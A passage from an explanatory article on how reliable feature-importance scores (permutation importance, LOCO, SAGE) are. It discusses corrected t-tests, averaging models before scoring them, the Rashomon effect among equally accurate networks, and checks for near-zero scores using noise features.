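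These experiments used explanations of single predictions, so the instability came from random draws. The same theory applies to global scores, with data rows as the samples, but we can't infer from these results how many global ranks would be stable. Global scores computed from the same rows are also correlated, which violates the independence assumption. An analyst comparing two features chosen in advance can avoid this problem by calculating the difference between their scores in each row and testing the average difference.

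### Which intervals can be trusted?

Burk and colleagues reviewed the available methods when deciding what to include in xplainfi. The main concern is *coverage*, or how often an interval contains the true value.

| Measure | Method in xplainfi | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Corrected t-test over repeated training splits | Coverage is better than without the correction, but imperfect |
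| Conditional permutation | Test of row-by-row changes in loss, using knockoffs or a forest-based sampler | Designed for one fixed model and test set |
| LOCO | Test of row-by-row changes in loss | The corrected t-test is also available, but nobody has studied it for LOCO |
| SAGE | None beyond the experimental use of the corrected t-test | The coverage of the intervals from its sampling algorithm is unclear |

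To use the corrected t-test, an analyst trains a new model on each of several random splits of the data. The splits share most of their training rows, so the scores vary less than independent scores would. Nadeau and Bengio's correction multiplies the variance between scores by $1/J + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ instead of $1/J$, where $J$ is the number of splits. With 15 splits and two thirds of the rows used for training, the correction makes the confidence intervals nearly three times as wide. An analyst who tests many features must also correct for the number of tests.

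A valid test can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a feature. In one of Burk and colleagues' worked examples, the outcome is $2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise, $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$, and $X_4$ is irrelevant and independent of everything else. A random forest's loss rose by only 0.004 when they refitted it without $X_4$, compared with 0.75 without $X_1$, yet the LOCO test gave $X_4$ a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-33}$. The refitted forest did predict slightly worse, even though $X_4$ contains no information. The software's default settings may be why. At each split, the forest considers a random subset of features whose size is the square root of the total number, rounded down, so the full forest considered two of its four features and the refitted forest only one of its three. The conditional permutation test, which doesn't refit the model, gave $X_4$ a p-value of 0.40.

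### A network that has not learned the effect

More test rows would make the result for $X_4$ even more significant, because the error comes from the models. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, analyse this kind of error through a model's *excess risk* $\mathcal{E}$, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the ideal predictor. It has three parts:

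- *Approximation error* arises when no model of the chosen type can represent the ideal predictor.
- *Estimation error* comes from the limited number of training rows.
- *Optimisation error* comes from the training procedure, including its random starting weights.

For LOCO, they show that

$$\text{LOCO}_j^{\text{estimated}} - \text{LOCO}_j^{\text{ideal}} = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O(n^{-1/2}),$$

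where $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ is the excess risk of the model refitted without the feature. The last term is the error from the limited number of test rows. The rest has the same form as Zhao and Williamson's formula from the first section.

Earlier theory assumed that, as the data grow, the excess risk shrinks faster than the last term. Paillard and colleagues doubt this for large networks, whose prediction error may shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With 20 features, halving the error at that rate would take about four million times as many rows. However, real data often have a simpler structure that makes learning easier.

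Their remedy is to train several models, average their predictions, and score the averaged model. Averaging the *scores* of the separate models is not the same. Suppose that an independent feature has variance 1 and that its best coefficient is 1, but one network has learned 0.5 and another 1.5. The formulas from the section on noise features give the following scores:

| | Coefficient | Permutation importance | SAGE value |
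|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Network B | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Average of the two scores | – | 2 | 0.75 |
| Score of the averaged network | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both networks have SAGE values that are too low, so the average of the two is also too low. Averaging the networks' predictions instead cancels their errors before SAGE is computed. For permutation importance, averaging the scores and averaging the predictions give the same result here, because with independent features and squared error, shuffling leaves the average squared prediction unchanged and the rest of the formula is linear in the predictions.

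Real networks' errors cancel less neatly. For LOCO under squared error, Paillard and colleagues find that scoring an average of $B$ models multiplies the error of the averaged scores by

$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. It can't fall below $\rho$ however many models we add. The derivation also assumes that any error common to all the models is equally large with and without the feature. If every network has learned a coefficient of 0.5, the averaged network has too, and the SAGE value stays at 0.75.

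Paillard and colleagues tested the idea on three known functions with 20 features, including a version of the Ishigami function with correlated inputs. They used random forests and networks with three hidden layers, and treated scores computed from 100,000 rows as the true values. Over 100 repetitions, scoring the averaged model made LOCO and SAGE more accurate and better at separating relevant from irrelevant features. Averaging the scores sometimes reduced their variance more, but left a larger systematic error. The two approaches barely differed for permutation importance, even though the averaged model predicted much better.

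They also predicted body mass index for 46,382 UK Biobank participants. From 2,922 blood proteins, they kept the 50 with the strongest individual associations, and trained ten boosted-tree models instead of networks. The averaged model had an $R^2$ of 0.62, compared with a mean of 0.54 for the separate models. Leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, had a high LOCO score whether the researchers scored the averaged model or averaged the separate models' scores. Two proteins linked to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, also stood out with the averaged model, but their error bars largely overlapped zero when the researchers averaged the separate scores.

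Nobody knows the true scores here, but the biology makes it plausible that the near-zero scores were errors. Averaging may have helped more than it usually would, because the ten models had learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and some of these settings probably produced poor models.

Averaging doesn't help with an audit of a single deployed network. If that network has learned a coefficient of 0.5, a permutation importance of 1 correctly describes it.

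### Equally accurate networks with different rankings

Networks A and B are equally accurate, since each misses the best coefficient by 0.5, but the feature's permutation importance is three times as high in B. If both networks have correctly learned another feature with an importance of 2, the other feature ranks first in A and second in B. Researchers call such disagreement among good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

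A network's accuracy constrains the scores of minor features least. Suppose an independent feature accounts for 1 percent of the target's variance. A network that ignores it loses only 0.01 in $R^2$, which could easily go unnoticed. The feature scores zero in that network, although it would score above zero in one that had learned its effect.

Differences can be larger when features are redundant. If a network can recognise a bird by its beak or its wings, it may rely on whichever it learns first. Once it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, learning the other would do little to reduce the training error. Paillard and colleagues cite theoretical work on such data by Allen-Zhu and Li, who showed that averaging a few networks, typically fewer than ten, can greatly reduce the optimisation error. Different networks learn different cues, and the average uses more of them.

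### Checking a near-zero score

An analyst can check for the three kinds of error in turn:

1. **Repeat the draws.** Keep the network and the rows the same, and use new shuffles or more passes until the standard error is well below the smallest score that would matter. For SAGE, increase the number of replacement sets too. Then recompute the score on resampled test rows.
2. **Change the seed and refit.** Train several networks from different random starts. Some should also use resampled training rows, because a new seed reveals only the optimisation error. Look at the spread of the scores as well as their average. To estimate LOCO or SAGE importance in the data, score the averaged network.
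3. **Add noise features.** Shuffle copies of the feature's column, add them to the data before training, and score them in the same way as the original.

Several noise features are better than one. With 19, an irrelevant feature that is independent of the others has only a 5 percent chance of outscoring all the noise features. Adding them may change the network slightly, so the analyst should compare scores only within the new network.

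It is often better to compare a feature's score with the scores of noise features than with zero. In the overfitted regression from an earlier section, noise features had an average SAGE value of −0.02 on new rows, so a feature that scored zero would have done better than typical noise. In Burk and colleagues' LOCO example, noise scored above zero. $X_4$, which is pure noise, scored 0.004, while the correlated feature $X_2$ scored only 0.002, even though its p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ looks like strong evidence that it adds information.

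A shuffled copy is a fair comparison only for a feature that is independent of the others. An irrelevant feature that correlates with a relevant one can score higher than every shuffled copy, because the network may put some of the relevant feature's weight on it. A knockoff is a better comparison in that case, since it keeps the original's correlations with the other features.
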